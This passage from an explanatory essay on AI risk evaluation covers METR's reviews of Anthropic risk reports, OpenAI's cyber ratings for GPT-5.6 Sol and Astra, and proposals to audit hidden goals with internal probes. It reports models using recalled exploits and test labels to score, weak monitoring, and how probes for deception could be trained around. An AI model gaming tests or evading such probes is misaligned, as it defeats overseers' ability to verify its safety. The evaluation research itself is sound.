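Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it would have missed mistakes by people who underestimated the model. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations. The survey's title named the safety level at issue, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards lower answers. METR also doubted that staff can judge such things well. In its own trial, experienced programmers had expected AI to save time on tasks that took longer with it.

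Even a perfect survey would not have shown that the risk was low. Anthropic reasoned that it was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up research dramatically without full automation, for example if it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The lack of reports is better evidence here than it is for cyberattacks, because many people were openly trying to automate research and had good reason to announce a success. With only the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

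### When the tests no longer set a limit

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, had the same problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

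METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

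METR's agreement is based on an inability argument, so it gives little reassurance about later models. Better safeguards could have supported a low rating for longer, but METR didn't think the evidence for them was strong enough.

METR's warning about partial automation soon became relevant. In November, it estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range about 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. But METR also concluded that AI couldn't on its own make the most important contributions to training models, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

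Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" part of its threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The words "or expect" in the policy allowed Anthropic to act on a forecast. If the policy had required a confident observation of doubled progress, Anthropic could have waited, because METR's range started at 1.3, below 2.

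### OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings

In July 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity but below Critical. To rule out Critical, it had the model look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, for days at a time with a large computing budget. OpenAI used automated checks to determine whether each attack worked. The model found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI applied the same conclusion to two smaller GPT-5.6 models because they did worse on proxy tasks.

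This null result was fairly strong evidence because the targets were real and the effort was large, but the margin was small. OpenAI thought the model's main weakness was in judging which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into an attack. The Critical threshold covers work without human help, so the rating could be correct even if an expert attacker could easily supply that judgement.

Four weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra. It had studied the new results for only a few days. It moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the threshold. The rule-out standard had brought the precautions forward by 25 days.

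OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Some of that score may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

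OpenAI's experts then gave Astra source code, standard tools, internet access and up to 64 helper agents. They could supervise it for safety but couldn't offer ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a well-protected operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

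Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though its tests had no public internet access and it may have used a stricter meaning of "hardened". OpenAI's definition also requires exploits in "many" well-protected systems, but the card gives details for only one browser and one operating system. The public evidence therefore supports the rating but does not quite meet the definition's literal wording. Astra later took over a hardened practice network in the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, which made the rating more convincing.

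In biology, OpenAI still had to argue that Astra was below Critical, and that case is weaker. Astra fell short of the pass mark on all four tests for that level. On one, which asks a model to predict how mutations change a protein's function, it scored 0.40 against a pass mark of 0.60. But three of the tests were new, and OpenAI set their pass marks partly by surveying 14 outside experts and described the approach as preliminary. Nobody has yet shown how far the pass marks are from a dangerous level of capability.

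A very low score can be weak evidence of a limit, as an older test that OpenAI retired shows. The test presented five proteins but did not state that only one would bind to the target. Astra scored 0%, although picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. The zero may reflect Astra's interpretation of the question more than its knowledge of proteins. Some intermediate versions of the model had also inferred from a label in the test software that there was only one right answer.

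### What outside standards require

The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin, as well as elicitation that matches what likely misusers could manage. A company may go ahead only if the risk is still acceptable after allowing for improvements after testing, abilities that the tests failed to bring out, and safeguards that people might get round. This is a rule-out standard in form, but the code gives no figure for the margin. Anthropic's experience with its sixfold buffer suggests that a figure would have been hard to justify.

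STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers how developers report tests for chemical and biological risks. It includes a three-page template and is meant to give outsiders enough detail to judge how rigorous a test was. Like the form Kaur proposes for null results, it would expose many weak arguments, including any based on a survey that can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 49% one. But it doesn't specify what result a model needs, so a developer could follow it fully and still report a poor test.

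Outsiders also need access to evidence that developers don't publish. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could veto publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It couldn't veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. Even so, Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind METR's November estimate, and McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the evidence would have shown competitors how to speed up their own research.

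Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions themselves. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and they publish their findings. Anthropic had not met the threshold when it wrote the policy, so the requirement has only recently become relevant.

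### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that more of the usual testing won't satisfy the rules governments are writing. Those rules increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden goals, won't escape control and has only limited catastrophic capability. Testers mostly see what a model does, and a model that hides something during a test leaves the same record as one with nothing to hide.

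They call a safety claim fragile if independent people can't check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't justify inferring the claim from the test, though the claim may still be true. Anthropic's February finding on automated research fits this description well, since METR agreed with the finding but considered the evidence for it inadequate.

The audit gap is the difference between the access to a model that a rule's evidence depends on and the access independent evaluators normally get. Seth and Sankarapu rank access from observing behaviour, through reading documents, to examining a model's internals. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, and discussed seven in detail. All seven had a gap for at least one of their claims. They thought better access arrangements could close the gap for the EU's rules on the riskiest models. They were more pessimistic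 about California's SB-53, which kept an earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped that bill's requirement for a third party's judgement on safety.

These ratings involve considerable judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 texts against the original wording. They also distinguish what the law accepts from what anyone can verify. A company may comply by documenting its own process, even if no outsider can confirm the result.

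Seth and Sankarapu's argument is stronger for hidden goals than for capabilities. Testers can fine-tune a model to bring out a hidden ability, and in the experiments with password-locked models a single good example was often enough. There is no equally direct way to bring out a hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for narrow limits on capability. Such tests are harder to rely on for catastrophic capabilities, because testers may have no good examples to train on and can't list every route to harm.

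They propose adding evidence from inside the model. A developer would train a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect whether a request involves the behaviour in question. The developer would then disable parts of the model to see which ones produce the behaviour, and compare the model before and after safety training. An independent evaluator would repeat these tests on secure hardware and judge the results against pass marks set in advance. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

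Those figures are less reassuring when deception is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, 91% of the answers it flags would not be deceptive. A developer could also train a model to pass the probe's checks. Seth and Sankarapu call this false confidence the strongest objection to their plan, so they want three types of evidence and a voluntary pilot. If the pilot fails, they think governments should ask developers to prove less.

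### Who should bear the burden of proof

People who want developers to prove a limit argue that a developer can later lift an unnecessary restriction, but nobody can undo a pandemic that a model helped cause. A rule-in standard also rewards weak testing, because a company that tests badly finds fewer dangerous abilities and faces fewer restrictions. Under a rule-out standard, weak tests count against the company, as long as someone independent checks how likely those tests were to find the ability.

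No test can rule out every possible technique, so the opposing argument is that requiring this would make developers restrict every capable model indefinitely, including harmless ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes some drawbacks of restriction in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's filters block many legitimate biology requests in order to miss very few dangerous ones. Biologists joke about the filters, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Amodei adds that Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't offer them generally until June, and probably lost much of its lead. Amodei has an interest in stressing these drawbacks, but the trade-off in the filters is real.

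Restrictions can also reduce safety. OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at using them in real attacks, so wide access could help defenders first. For Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Anthropic similarly argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. This is a reason not to pause alone, but it isn't evidence that any model is safe.

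Precaution also helps only if the safeguards run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters failed to cover contractors' chats for eleven months from May 2025, the month Anthropic introduced the filters as a precaution for Opus 4.

A developer can reduce the harm from a mistaken restriction by matching the restriction to the evidence. If vetted security researchers keep their access while everyone else gets a more limited version, R falls, and so does the minimum probability of danger that justifies the restriction. In the earlier example, halving R lowers that probability from 1% to about 0.5%. A company that hosts a model can start with strict restrictions when the evidence is weak and relax them as it learns more. It can't do this once it has published the weights, so the case for requiring proof of a limit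 is strongest before publication.
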